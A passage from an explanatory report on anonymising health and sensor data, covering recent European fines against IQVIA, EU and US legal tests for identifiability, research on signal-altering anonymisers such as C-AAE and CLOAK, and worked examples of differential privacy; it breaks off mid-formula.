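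The Garante decided that the data was personal, which meant IQVIA had failed to meet several duties. It had no proper legal basis for using the health data, had not given patients enough information, had set no retention periods, had not assessed the risks in advance and had inadequate security. The €7 million fine covers all these failures, not only the failed anonymisation.

According to Rijo, the Garante held IQVIA responsible from the moment the records left the doctors' computers, and not merely as a recipient of coded data, because the company had paid for the add-on and written its instructions.

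The Garante gave IQVIA two options. To continue, the company must find a legal basis, inform patients, carry out a risk assessment and formally appoint the doctors to process data on its behalf, all within 120 days. That period ends on 21 January 2027 at the earliest, counting from the date of the decision. The other option is for the doctors to anonymise the records themselves, independently of IQVIA and with safeguards that the Garante specifies.

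Having the doctors do it is difficult. If every patient keeps one code for decades, the new database could have the same weakness as the old one. Changing the codes, as is done with some electricity data, would prevent researchers from seeing whether people who took a drug in 2015 developed an illness in 2020.

IQVIA replied on the day the decision became public. According to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026), the company reserves the right to appeal, calls data protection an absolute priority and says it continues to cooperate with the Garante. No appeal seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

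### Means reasonably likely to be used

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about anyone who is identified or identifiable. Under recital 26, regulators deciding whether someone is identifiable must consider all the means, such as singling out, that the data holder or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Regulators must take into account the cost and time required and the technology available.

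*Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a Council of the EU working paper for the member states, summarises how the EU Court of Justice has limited which means of identification count as reasonably likely to be used. A means does not count if the real risk is insignificant, because the law forbids identification or because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The paper's example of a legal ban is the EU's rules on sharing health data for research, which forbid recipients to re-identify anyone.

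A ban on re-identification works much better against a university with a reputation to lose than against a thief. What counts as too much effort also changes with technology. AI agents can now run searches for a few dollars that could take a human investigator hours. A file that was anonymous when it was released can therefore become personal data later, even if its contents haven't changed.

Besides referring to singling out, the Garante concluded that somebody could identify the patient from the isolated record by reasonable means. This second finding matters because, if being unique in a file were enough, nearly all detailed sensor data would be personal data.

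### The same data in different hands

The Court of Justice considered whose means of identifying people count in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, objected that the SRB had not told people Deloitte would receive their data.

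The Court ruled that coded data is not automatically personal for everyone who holds it. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They were personal data for Deloitte only if it could realistically identify the people who wrote them, with the key or by comparing the comments with other information. But the SRB still had to tell those people that Deloitte might receive their comments, because the duty to inform applies when an organisation collects the data and depends on whether that organisation can identify them.

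So the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. If the company that made Maria Lind's sensor bed shares her coded recordings, they remain personal data for the company because it has her account. A university with no named recordings and no practical way to get any might be able to treat them as anonymous. An insurer that holds a named recording of Maria's heartbeat probably could not. If the company posts the file online, it has to consider everyone who might download it, including the insurer.

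*Health data* (2026), an announcement by France's data protection authority (CNIL), describes two databases run by IQVIA's French subsidiary, one supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies and the other by several thousand doctors. The company relied on *EDPS v SRB* to argue that the data in them was anonymous. The CNIL disagreed and fined it €5 million on 26 May 2026, four months before the Italian decision.

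The CNIL considered the data personal because each patient had a unique identifier, the data was very detailed, and someone could identify people by combining it with public information. The doctors' database included marital status, number of children, weight, height, pulse and sick leave. The regulator also noted that, before the judgment, IQVIA had never disputed that the data was personal and had sought the CNIL's permission to process it.

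These reasons are compatible with the Court's approach. A holder without the key can still have other means of identifying people, and a long, detailed history makes those means easier to find. The judgment therefore helps a recipient of a few coded comments much more than a company with years of data on tens of millions of people.

### The law in December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to write a version of this approach into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify anyone from it, even if another organisation could. The proposal would also have let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymisation is good enough.

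Regulators objected to the Commission's text. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Opponents thought the text went beyond the Court's ruling, which was on the facts of one transfer.

The member states sided with the regulators. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that a compromise text of 20 February removed the new definition. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October and kept the existing definition, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced.

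The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, instead adds a new Article 29a on pseudonymisation. According to a Council explanatory note, the article would move part of recital 26 into the binding text and require the Board to issue an opinion on how to judge whether pseudonymisation stops others from identifying people. The draft also covers onward transfers, where a recipient who can't identify anyone passes the data to somebody who can.

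None of this was law in early December 2026. Parliament had not yet agreed its position when the governments announced theirs, and the negotiations can't start until it does. Tar (2026) reported in *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* that a draft from Parliament's civil liberties committee would delete several of the Commission's proposals to relax the GDPR. The Commission's definition therefore looks unlikely to be adopted.

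Guidance is moving in the Commission's direction, although legislation is not. On 7 July 2026 the Board adopted a draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), under which the same information may be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) calls this a "relative" approach and says the final text will replace a 2014 opinion. The Board took comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). It had apparently not adopted a final version by early December.

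### When an AI model counts as anonymous

A company may delete its recordings and keep only the model it trained on them. In Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024, the Board rejected the idea that such a model is always anonymous. Regulators must decide case by case, and a model passes only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
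- that someone could obtain such data, deliberately or by accident, by using the model.

The legal test here also covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. The developer should keep evidence, such as the results of tests against membership inference and attempts to reconstruct the training data.

The average result of such a test could mislead a regulator. In Knolle and colleagues' experiments, membership inference barely beat guessing for most patients but worked almost perfectly on a few. Because the Board's legal test concerns the individuals in the training data, a developer should have to show that those few patients are protected too.

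The test also does not cover everyone a sensor model could help identify. BCG-FM, the model of bed-sensor signals, could match recordings of sleepers who were not in its training data. A model like this could pass as anonymous because it reveals nothing about the people it was trained on, yet still help its user recognise other people. European law would then have to protect those people through the rules on the recordings and embeddings, which could be personal data for the user.

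### The two American routes

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives organisations two ways to de-identify health data.

Under Safe Harbor, an organisation must remove 18 types of identifier. They include names, most geographic detail, dates more precise than a year, ages over 89, phone numbers, e-mail and IP addresses, record and account numbers, device serial numbers, fingerprints, voiceprints, full-face photographs, and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that somebody could use the remaining information to identify a person.

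Under expert determination, someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is very small, and must document why. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small". The expert can consider who will receive the data, what other data they hold and what their contract forbids. The American test therefore depends partly on who holds the data, much like the European one after *EDPS v SRB*.

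Suppose a US hospital gives Maria a watch that records her heart rate every minute for a week, and then prepares the file for release under Safe Harbor.

| Original file | After Safe Harbor |
|---|---|
| Name and e-mail address | Removed |
| Watch serial number | Removed |
| Full date of birth | Year of birth |
| Five-digit ZIP code | First three digits, in all but sparsely populated areas |
| Date and time of each reading | Year, with the time of day and the order of the days |
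| 10,080 heart-rate readings | 10,080 heart-rate readings |
| Sex and diagnosis | Sex and diagnosis |

The entry for dates reflects a common reading of the rule, which restricts parts of dates but doesn't mention the time of day. The hospital can also give Maria a new random code, as long as it doesn't share the key.

The remaining file still shows when Maria slept, woke in the night and exercised, and it contains almost everything needed to match it to a named copy of the same week. If two people have a one in ten chance of having the same heart rate at any given minute, and 20 readings taken hours apart are independent, the expected number of people among 300 million who would match all 20 by accident is about one billionth, even after trying all 365 possible starting dates. Removing the dates therefore does very little to stop a company that has her watch account from identifying her.

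A heartbeat might itself be one of Safe Harbor's 18 identifiers, which include "biometric identifiers" such as fingerprints and voiceprints. One heart-rate reading per minute probably doesn't qualify. A raw electrocardiogram is a harder case, since small studies have identified people from it almost perfectly. But under 2012 guidance from the US health department, knowing about re-identification studies does not in itself amount to actual knowledge that a particular file is identifiable, so a hospital that knows about the research on heartbeat matching can still use Safe Harbor.

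Expert determination suits such data better because an expert can ask for five-minute averages, a random selection of days or a secure system that researchers can't download from. But the result depends heavily on the expert. Two experts can reasonably disagree, for example, about whether a watch company is an expected recipient.

Under Safe Harbor, IQVIA could have kept much of the detail in the Italian database that worried the Garante. The rule allows year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and a random code that links one patient's records. IQVIA would still have had to remove exact dates, finer locations and the names of the 3,370 patients.

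### Watches, beds and meters outside HIPAA

HIPAA applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, companies that process medical claims, and their contractors. It doesn't cover a company merely for collecting health data, so if Maria buys a Fitbit or a sensor bed for herself, her data normally falls outside HIPAA. Readings from electricity meters, motion sensors and Wi-Fi routers normally do too. If her hospital hires Fitbit to monitor her, HIPAA covers the data Fitbit handles for the hospital.

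At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as promising anonymity and not providing it. Its Health Breach Notification Rule requires the companies behind many health apps and connected devices to tell customers if identifiable health data leaks or if they share it without permission. The FTC amended the rule in 2024 to make clear that it covers these companies. Neither the rule nor the ban on unfair or deceptive practices lists data fields that companies must delete.

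Some states go further:

- Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, requires consent to collect or share health data beyond what a service needs. It also covers health information that a company infers from other data, which could include illness inferred from motion sensors. Individuals can sue.
- California's consumer privacy law counts gait patterns, and sleep, health or exercise data, as biometric information if they contain identifying information. It applies mainly to larger businesses.
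- California also restricts electricity companies from sharing customers' meter data without consent, with some exceptions.

The Washington and California consumer laws exempt de-identified data only if the company takes measures to prevent re-identification, publicly commits not to attempt it and binds recipients to the same terms. HIPAA doesn't set these conditions for Safe Harbor data, so once a hospital has released the data, the federal rule doesn't forbid an outside recipient from trying to identify the patients. California passed a ban on re-identifying such patient data in 2020, with exceptions.

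### How strict should the test be?

Business groups fear that a strict European test makes pseudonymisation pointless. The D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven EU countries, told legislators that dropping the Commission's new definition "is not a good idea". Replacing names with codes costs money and makes data harder to use, so recipients have less reason to ask for coded data if it carries the same legal duties as named data.

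Companies still have reason to pseudonymise data, because the GDPR recognises it as a security measure and a research safeguard, and a leak of pseudonymised records usually does less harm. These benefits are less definite than exemption from the law. There is no good measurement of how companies respond.

The harm to research is easier to see. According to Rijo, IQVIA's database received no new records from Italian doctors after a June 2023 Garante decision and a later Milan court judgment in a case involving THIN, another company using doctors' records. Rijo also reports that IQVIA used its existing records less. Mondaq's *Did I really anonymize that data?* calls the THIN decision controversial. A database without new records can't show the side effects of drugs that come onto the market later, so the loss affects patients too.

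Critics also distrust the regulators who would apply any new test. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that these regulators have stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would interpret new exemptions narrowly too. Article 29a has the same regulators write the criteria.

On the other side, EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the decision to keep the old definition (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The French case shows what patients could lose without that definition. The CNIL found that IQVIA's doctors' database had no multi-factor login and that the company did not regularly check access logs for either database. None of the four pharmacies inspectors visited told customers about the transfer to IQVIA, and the pharmacy software sent data even when customers had refused. If the data had been anonymous, customers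 would have had no right to refuse and the CNIL could not have ordered IQVIA to fix its security.

Those security failures also weaken the case for treating the data as anonymous. Coded records may be anonymous for a company that has no named data to compare them with, but a thief might sell them to someone who has such data.

The measured attacks support a test of anonymity that depends on who holds the data. A week of Maria's heart rate is close to useless to a stranger but easy to match for a company with her account, so a single label would be wrong for one of them. But European law is all or nothing, so an organisation that convinces itself it can't identify anyone no longer has to secure the data, inform anyone or limit how long it keeps it. The conditions in Washington and California are a more promising model, because a company there loses the exemption if it breaks its promise or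 passes the data on without binding the recipient. These conditions would work only if regulators checked, and the Garante's inspectors did not arrive until April 2025, when some of IQVIA's records were more than 20 years old.

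## Altering sensor signals to hide the wearer's identity

A company can hide the wearer's identity by altering the signal before it leaves the watch or phone, instead of relying on legal conditions. A physiotherapy app, for example, has to detect whether a patient is walking or climbing stairs, but it doesn't need the details of their gait, which are enough to identify people within small groups. Removing those details is difficult because the same readings reflect both the activity and the person's identity. The force of a footstep helps distinguish stairs from level ground, but it also varies from person to person.

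### A reward for the activity and a penalty for the person

*Mobile Sensor Data Anonymization* (2018) introduced the anonymising autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes a signal into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the signal from them. Ordinary training rewards an exact copy, whereas this version learns to leave the person out. In simplified form, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

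*L* = *λ*·*I*(person; altered signal) − *I*(activity; altered signal).

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that the altered signal reveals about the person or the activity. Identifying one of 24 equally likely people takes 4.6 bits, and identifying one of four equally common activities takes 2 bits. The weight *λ* sets the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Suppose one version of the network reveals 1 bit about the person and 1.9 bits about the activity, while another reveals 0.2 and 1.6. With *λ* = 0.1 they score −1.8 and −1.58, and training selects the lower score, which belongs to the more useful version. With *λ* = 1 they score −0.9 and −1.4, so training selects the more private version.

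The fuller objective in *Privacy and Utility Preserving Sensor-Data Transformations* (2019) adds a penalty for changing the signal more than necessary, so that existing apps can still use it. Mutual information is hard to calculate for signals like these, so training relies on neural networks trained to recognise the person and the activity. The autoencoder therefore learns to hide the wearer's identity from one particular attacker, and a different attacker may still identify them.

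### Adding a compression step

Fujimoto, Nakamura and Arakawa (2025), in *C-AAE*, found that the autoencoder protected people less well when they did a wider range of activities. Their method adds compression:

1. Cut the signal into windows of 128 readings, which last 2.56 or 1.28 seconds depending on the sensor.
2. Run each window through an anonymising autoencoder.
3. Store the change from each value to the next instead of the value itself, and round it to a multiple of a step size.

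The step size adapts to the signal:

*s*ₜ = *α*·*s*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *α*)·*β*·|Δ*z*ₜ₋₁|,

where Δ*z* is the latest change, *α* determines how slowly the step adapts and *β* scales it. If the step was 0.2, the signal has just jumped by 1, and *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the new step is 0.35. A following change of 0.4 is then stored as 0.35. Rounding is therefore coarse during bursts of movement and fine in quiet stretches. It removes some of the personal quirks that the autoencoder missed and makes the data about 75% smaller.

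Fujimoto and colleagues used two public datasets. In MotionSense, 24 people did six activities with a phone in their trouser pocket. In PAMAP2, nine people did 12 activities with sensors on the hand, chest and ankle. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The PAMAP2 scores are based on data from all three sensors.

| Dataset and classifier | Task | Unprotected | Autoencoder alone | C-AAE |
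|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionSense, neural network | Activity | 0.903 | 0.883 | 0.874 |
| MotionSense, neural network | Person | 0.532 | 0.259 | 0.073 |
| PAMAP2, neural network | Activity | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.700 |
| PAMAP2, neural network | Person | 0.990 | 0.250 | 0.157 |
| PAMAP2, decision trees | Activity | 0.914 | 0.921 | 0.894 |
| PAMAP2, decision trees | Person | 0.717 | 0.460 | 0.323 |

Random guessing would name the right person 4.2% of the time in MotionSense and 11.1% in PAMAP2.

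According to the abstract, C-AAE lowers the score for recognising people by 10 to 15 points compared with the autoencoder alone, and keeps activity recognition within 5 points of the unprotected signal. In the full results, however, the score for recognising people fell by 19 points on MotionSense, but rose slightly for two of the four sensor combinations with one simple classifier on PAMAP2. Activity recognition scores fell by more than 5 points in 12 of the 19 PAMAP2 tests, and by 16 points in the worst.

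Most worryingly, the decision trees are much worse than the neural network at recognising people from the unprotected signal, but twice as good on the altered signal. A company that chose its test attacker by performance on raw data would have picked the neural network and badly underestimated the risk. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the data format played a part, as the neural network received only the overall strength of each movement, while the trees received averages, extremes and dominant frequencies.

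Their standard was that an attacker should do no better than chance, and they acknowledge that C-AAE rarely met it. Some of the tests that did meet it are hard to interpret. With the chest and ankle sensors, the neural network assigned nearly every window to the same person. An attack that always names the same one of nine people is right 11.1% of the time but has an average F1 of only about 0.02. Comparing F1 with the chance of a correct guess, as they do, can therefore make an attack look weaker than it is.

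### Attackers who retrain

Anyone who can run the altering software can put labelled recordings through it and train a new model on the output. Hajihassani, Ardakanian and Khazaei (2020), in *Anonymizing Sensor Data on the Edge*, tested this attack on MotionSense, with gender as the attribute to hide instead of identity. They gave the attacker a fifth of the altered training data with the true labels. The new model correctly inferred gender from the anonymising autoencoder's output 93.7% of the time, about as often as a model could from the raw signal. The output therefore still contained the information about gender, although it had misled the network the autoencoder was trained against.

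One method turns each window of sensor data into an embedding. If the window comes from a woman walking, the method subtracts the average embedding for women walking, adds the average for men walking and rebuilds the signal. An attacker trained on raw data then identified the wearer's gender correctly only 17.8% of the time. But with two possible answers, an attacker who reversed every answer would be right 82% of the time, and a retrained attacker was right 98.8% of the time.

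Hajihassani and colleagues then used a virtual coin toss to decide whether to switch the apparent gender in each window. This reduced the retrained attacker's accuracy to 77.2%. A perfect switch would have reduced it to chance, so the altered windows must have kept some trace of the wearer's true gender.

Yang and Ardakanian (2025), in *CLOAK*, got much closer to guessing with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, which turns random noise into realistic data step by step. CLOAK replaces each window of sensor data as follows:

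1. One network summarises the activity. Its training rewards similar summaries for the same activity, whoever did it, so the summary tends to leave out the person.
2. The diffusion model removes noise in 50 steps to build a new window that fits the summary.
3. At each step, another network that predicts gender pushes the window away from the user's true gender.

The noise that the model removes at each step is

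*ε* = (1 + *w*ᵤ)·*ε*₁ − *w*ᵤ·*ε*₀ + *w*ₛ·√(1 − *ᾱ*)·∇log *p*(true gender),

where *ε*₁ is the model's estimate of the noise when it has the activity summary and *ε*₀ is its estimate without it. A larger *w*ᵤ makes the activity clearer. The last part is the direction in which the true gender becomes easier to recognise, so removing it hides the gender, and *w*ₛ sets how strongly. The factor 1 − *ᾱ* reflects how much noise is left. A user can change both weights without retraining the model, whereas *λ* is fixed during training.

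On four MotionSense activities, CLOAK reduced activity-recognition accuracy from 97.5% to 97.2%. An attacker trained on raw data inferred gender correctly 93.5% of the time from the original signal and 50.0% of the time from the altered one. After retraining on altered data with the true labels, one neural network reached 54% and a larger transformer reached 57%. The dataset has 14 men and 10 women, so always guessing "man" would be right about 58% of the time if everyone contributed equal amounts of data.

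These figures are for single windows of 2.56 seconds, and a real attacker may have hours of data. If the 57% reflects a weak but real clue, and errors in different windows are independent, a majority vote over 101 windows, or just over four minutes of data, would be right about 92% of the time. If the transformer has only learned to answer "man" more often, voting would not help. Yang and Ardakanian don't report testing a majority vote. The scores for recognising people in C-AAE also come from single windows, but Saleheen and colleagues identified people from wrist movements by averaging over many windows.

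### A hidden trait and a hidden person

Yang and Ardakanian call the test with retrained networks a "re-identification attack", but the networks predict gender rather than identity, so in this report's terms it is attribute inference. A method can hide someone's gender and still leave the person recognisable. In another test, on photographs of 33 people's faces, Yang and Ardakanian set CLOAK to hide gender and keep identity. Gender recognition fell to the level of guessing, but a network still recognised the person 96.6% of the time.

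An experiment with recordings of 60 people saying digits came closer to testing whether CLOAK hides identity. CLOAK was set to keep the digit and hide the speaker's gender. An attacker trained on the original recordings recognised the speaker about 97% of the time before the change. Afterwards, its success rate was within about half a percentage point of the 1.7% expected from guessing. Setting CLOAK to keep the accent as well left more identifying information in the signal, and the attacker then recognised the speaker about 17% of the time.

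The user also has to name the traits to hide. In a test on 36 people with gender as the only listed trait, an attacker could identify which of three weight groups a person belonged to 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 92% on the raw signal. Adding weight to the list reduced the attacker's accuracy almost to the level of guessing. This works for known traits, but users can't list a disease that researchers haven't yet learned to detect from the way someone walks.

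CLOAK also needs a fairly powerful device. On a small computer with a graphics processor, it took 204 milliseconds to process each window, but a new window arrives every 200 milliseconds. A watch might have to send its raw signal to another device for processing, and that device would then need protection too.

### Hiding a bath or an outing

Home sensors may record activities that people want to keep private. *PrivateHub* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets the owner choose which activities to hide, such as taking a bath or leaving home. A diffusion model first learns from other homes what the sensors record during each activity. Further training in the owner's home makes the model's output more like real records of permitted activities and less like generated records of hidden ones. Outside companies receive only the generated data.

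In one home from the CASAS project, a classifier recognised baths 78% of the time in the original data and 38% in the generated data. It recognised leaving home 83% and 39% of the time. Recognition of the permitted activities stayed at 84%, but in another home it fell from 84% to 72.5%. Replacing each hidden stretch with a random real stretch of another activity lowered recognition of the hidden activities further, to between 24% and 26%, but reduced recognition of the permitted activities to 62%.

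An attacker who adapted to the generated data recognised the hidden activities 45% of the time, compared with 39% for an ordinary attacker. The size of this increase is hard to interpret because Gao and colleagues say the ordinary attacker was also trained on generated data.

They also assume that the attacker can't learn anything from timing, which is a strong assumption for a home. Lee and colleagues inferred an outing from a long gap in a sensor log. To hide an outing, the generated data must show movement in an empty home. That would mislead a burglar, but also a care service checking whether the resident had come back. PrivateHub also doesn't try to hide which household a record comes from.

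### Replacing locations with kinds of place

Publishing only the facts that a task needs is simpler than altering a detailed signal. Phan and Le (2025), in *From Coordinates to Context*, did this for a model that detects stress in students. They used phone locations recorded every 20 minutes over ten weeks from 48 students at Dartmouth College. They converted the coordinates into 103 kinds of place using a map on their own server. A language model then received only the names of these kinds and sorted them into seven groups, such as home, school and recreation. Its choices matched manual labels 91.3% of the time. The final data contains totals, such as hours at home during the day, along with the day and week.

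The attacker has some days of each person's data, labelled with their identity, and tries to work out who produced the data from the other days. Phan and Le repeated this with 83 people in Beijing whose phones had recorded much more detailed locations.

| Share of days the attacker has labelled | Students, coordinates | Students, encoded | Beijing, coordinates | Beijing, ungrouped kinds of place | Beijing, encoded |
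|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 25% | 63% | 99% | 47% |
| 50% | 69% | 22% | 61% | 99% | 45% |
| 20% | 57% | 15% | 51% | 96% | 36% |

Guessing would be right about 2% of the time among the students and 1% in Beijing. The encoding therefore makes people much harder to identify, but they are still far from anonymous.

The Beijing results also show that the attack on coordinates was weak. It used only simple statistics, such as each day's average latitude, and was right less often than the attack on kinds of place. Anyone with the coordinates can look up the kinds of place, so the true risk of publishing coordinates in that test is at least 96% to 99%. The encoding therefore prevents more identifications than the comparison with coordinates suggests.

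The data lost little of its usefulness. With random splits of the data, the stress model had an F1 of 64%, compared with 65% when it also had students' class schedules, deadlines and repeated visits to the same address. Neither version was very accurate, and both were right about 62% of the time on students who were not in the training data. The encoding also suits only tasks planned in advance. For example, a researcher who later wanted to study exposure to air pollution would need the coordinates.

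### When an altered voice still gives someone away

A disguised voice can still identify the speaker. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) tested four systems that disguise a speaker's voice on recordings of 72 celebrities. In their attack, classifiers trained on undisguised speech predict the speaker's gender, age group, accent and profession from one recording. The attacker then looks for a person with the same four details, without comparing voices, and picks at random if several people match. This is a linkage attack in which the quasi-identifiers are inferred from the signal.

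The attacker's list contained either each person's true details or details that the same classifiers had inferred from that person's other, undisguised recordings. The table shows how often the attack found the right person, compared with 1.4% of the time by guessing.

| Recording | True details | Inferred details |
|---|---|---|
| Original voice | 28% | 33% |
| Disguised with McAdams | 24% | 22% |
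| Disguised with STTTS | 38% | 18% |
| Disguised with NAC | 30% | 29% |
| Disguised with ASRBN | 42% | 18% |

Three of the four disguises appear to have made people easier to find from their true details, but two of those results, 38% and 42%, conflict with another result in the paper. To match someone's true details, the attack must get all four guesses right, so it can't succeed more often than its least accurate guess is right. That guess was right only 26% of the time for STTTS (profession) and 36% for ASRBN (age). The NAC result has no such conflict, and the attack did about as well on NAC voices as on the original ones.

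The classifiers made many mistakes on disguised speech, but mistakes don't always protect the speaker. If a classifier identifies a Dutch actor as a German politician in every recording, the wrong description still links the recordings. Rahman and colleagues think such consistent errors explain why the attack on original voices worked better with inferred details than with true ones.

Altering motion data could fail in the same way if the altered signal still revealed demographic details, which accounted for most of the matching in the national activity survey.

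Rahman and colleagues' attacker couldn't run the disguising systems, so one retrained on their output might do better. Some researchers now test against retrained attackers from the start. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of body movements recorded as skeletons, describes two kinds of attacker. One uses models trained on raw recordings, including ten activity-recognition networks adapted to identify people and two gait-recognition systems. The other runs its own labelled recordings through the anonymiser and trains four networks on the result, with extra training and tuning for two of them. Testing against only the first kind gives little evidence of how well an anonymiser would resist an attacker who can get hold of the software.

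The tests of C-AAE and CLOAK on motion data had between 9 and 36 people. An attack may fail in such a small group only because it had so few people to learn from, and testing more attackers doesn't solve this problem. Nobody appears to have tested either method against an attacker trained on as many people as the bed-sensor model BCG-FM.

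## Differential privacy, synthetic data and controlled access

Tests of C-AAE and CLOAK show only how well they resist the attacks used in those tests. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any attacker can learn from the inclusion of one person's data, even if the attacker knows everyone else's data. A publisher gets this guarantee by adding random noise to the results, which makes them less accurate.

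### Why even an average needs noise

Suppose a study reports that its 1,000 wearers averaged 7,000 steps on 4 March. Maria Lind then withdraws, and the study publishes a corrected average of 6,998 for the other 999. Anyone can now calculate 1,000 × 7,000 − 999 × 6,998 = 8,998, which is Maria's step count for that day.

Differential privacy prevents this by requiring any result to be almost as likely without Maria's data as with it. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *S* and *S*′ that differ in one person's data, and any set *E* of possible results,

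Pr[*M*(*S*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*S*′) ∈ *E*].

If epsilon is 0, the two probabilities are equal and the result reveals nothing about anybody, but it is useless. Many methods meet a weaker version of the definition that adds a tiny number, delta, to the right-hand side of the inequality. Delta is roughly the chance that the limit fails.

The definition compares datasets that differ in one person's data, but a company could instead apply it to datasets that differ in one reading. That would hide whether Maria got up at 3 a.m. on a particular night, but not that she gets up most nights. If each reading has its own epsilon, the limit for a person with *k* readings can be as weak as *k* times epsilon. Even with a strict-sounding epsilon of 0.001 per reading, a year of steps per minute gives a limit of 525.6 for Maria's whole record, which is no protection.

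In a home, the company also has to decide which data to treat as one person's. If it protects all the data from one address as a single unit, the guarantee also covers Maria's visitors while they are there. But a carer who visits ten clients appears in the data from ten homes, and so gets a weaker guarantee than any of those clients.

### What epsilon means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker is 1% sure that Maria is in a dataset. The odds are 1 to 99, and an ε-differentially private release can multiply them by at most e^ε.

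| Epsilon | The most the attacker can be sure afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 8 | 97% |

An epsilon of 1 keeps an attacker's confidence close to that of their original guess, while an epsilon of 8 can leave the attacker nearly certain in the worst case. Two companies can therefore both advertise differential privacy but offer very different protection.

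Even a small epsilon does not stop attribute inference from general patterns. If a study links a certain heartbeat pattern to diabetes, a company that holds Maria's heart recordings can use that link to infer whether she is likely to have the disease. It could do so equally well if she had never joined the study, so this does not count as a leak of her data under differential privacy.

### A worked example with step counts

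A simple way to meet the definition is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which favours numbers near zero but occasionally gives large ones. The noise has a scale,

*b* = (the most that one person can change the result) / ε,

and it exceeds three times that scale about 5% of the time.

In the study of 1,000 wearers, suppose the number of wearers is fixed and public, epsilon is 1, and any day above 20,000 steps is counted as 20,000. Replacing Maria with someone else can then change the average by at most 20,000/1,000, or 20 steps, so the noise has a scale of 20 steps. This hardly affects research, because the average will usually be right to within 60 steps. But an attacker trying to work out Maria's own count has to multiply the average by 1,000, which turns an error of 20 steps into one of 20,000.

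The same average for 20 wearers with a rare disease needs noise with a scale of 1,000 steps, and one result in 20 will be off by more than 3,000 steps. An error that large could easily hide whether a treatment helped them walk more.

Publishing more detailed statistics also requires more noise. Suppose the study publishes the average step count for each of the 504 20-minute periods in a week, and counts at most 2,000 steps per person in each period. One person can change each average by up to 2 steps. Epsilons add up across releases, so if the study splits its total of 1 evenly, each average gets an epsilon of 1/504, and the noise scale is 2 × 504 = 1,008 steps. People who walk 7,000 steps a day average only about 97 in 20 minutes, so this much noise makes the published averages useless.

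Better methods need less noise. The even split allows for someone taking 2,000 steps in all 504 periods, or about a million steps in a week. The study can instead cap each person's weekly total at 140,000, seven times the original daily limit, and calculate the noise for the whole list at once. It can also use Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, which suits long lists because the amount needed depends on the square root of the sum of squared changes. The table uses the standard formula for Gaussian noise with a delta of one in 100,000 and compares all the methods by standard deviation.

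| Method, 1,000 wearers, epsilon 1 | Noise in each 20-minute average |
|---|---|
| Laplace, even split | 1,426 steps |
| Laplace, weekly total capped | 396 steps |
| Gaussian | 218 steps |
| Gaussian, weekly total capped | 115 steps |

The last method adds less than a tenth as much noise as the first, but the noise is still larger than the 97 steps being measured. More wearers would solve this problem, since the noise would fall to about 2 steps with the 59,018 Fitbit users in the All of Us programme.

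A small study could instead publish only the average step count for each hour of a typical day. These 24 averages need Laplace noise with a scale of 40 steps, compared with an hourly average of about 290 steps, so they would still show roughly when people are active.

Repeated releases from a long record also require more noise or a weaker guarantee. If the 1,000-person study published one average a week for a year under a total epsilon of 1, the noise scale for each average would be 52 × 20 = 1,040 steps. A company that resets its epsilon budget every week can advertise a limit of 1, although the limit for the year is 52.

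### Translating epsilon into the risk of an attack

Developers often need an epsilon as high as 8 or 10 to train a useful model, and in theory such values suggest a serious privacy risk. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that much of this apparent risk comes from a crude method of converting epsilon into risk.

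They describe a release by a curve instead of one number. Consider an attacker who tests whether Maria is in the data. If the attacker wrongly flags a share *α* of absent people, the attacker must miss at least a share *f*(*α*) of those who are present. The paper proves that

success ≤ 1 − *f*(baseline),

where the baseline is the attacker's chance of succeeding without the release. The same formula covers singling out a person's record, inferring an attribute and reconstructing the data. It assumes an attacker who knows everyone else's records and has a list of candidates for the missing one, so weaker attackers can't exceed the limit either.

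Gaussian noise has an exact curve, which gives

success ≤ Φ[Φ⁻¹(baseline) + *μ*],

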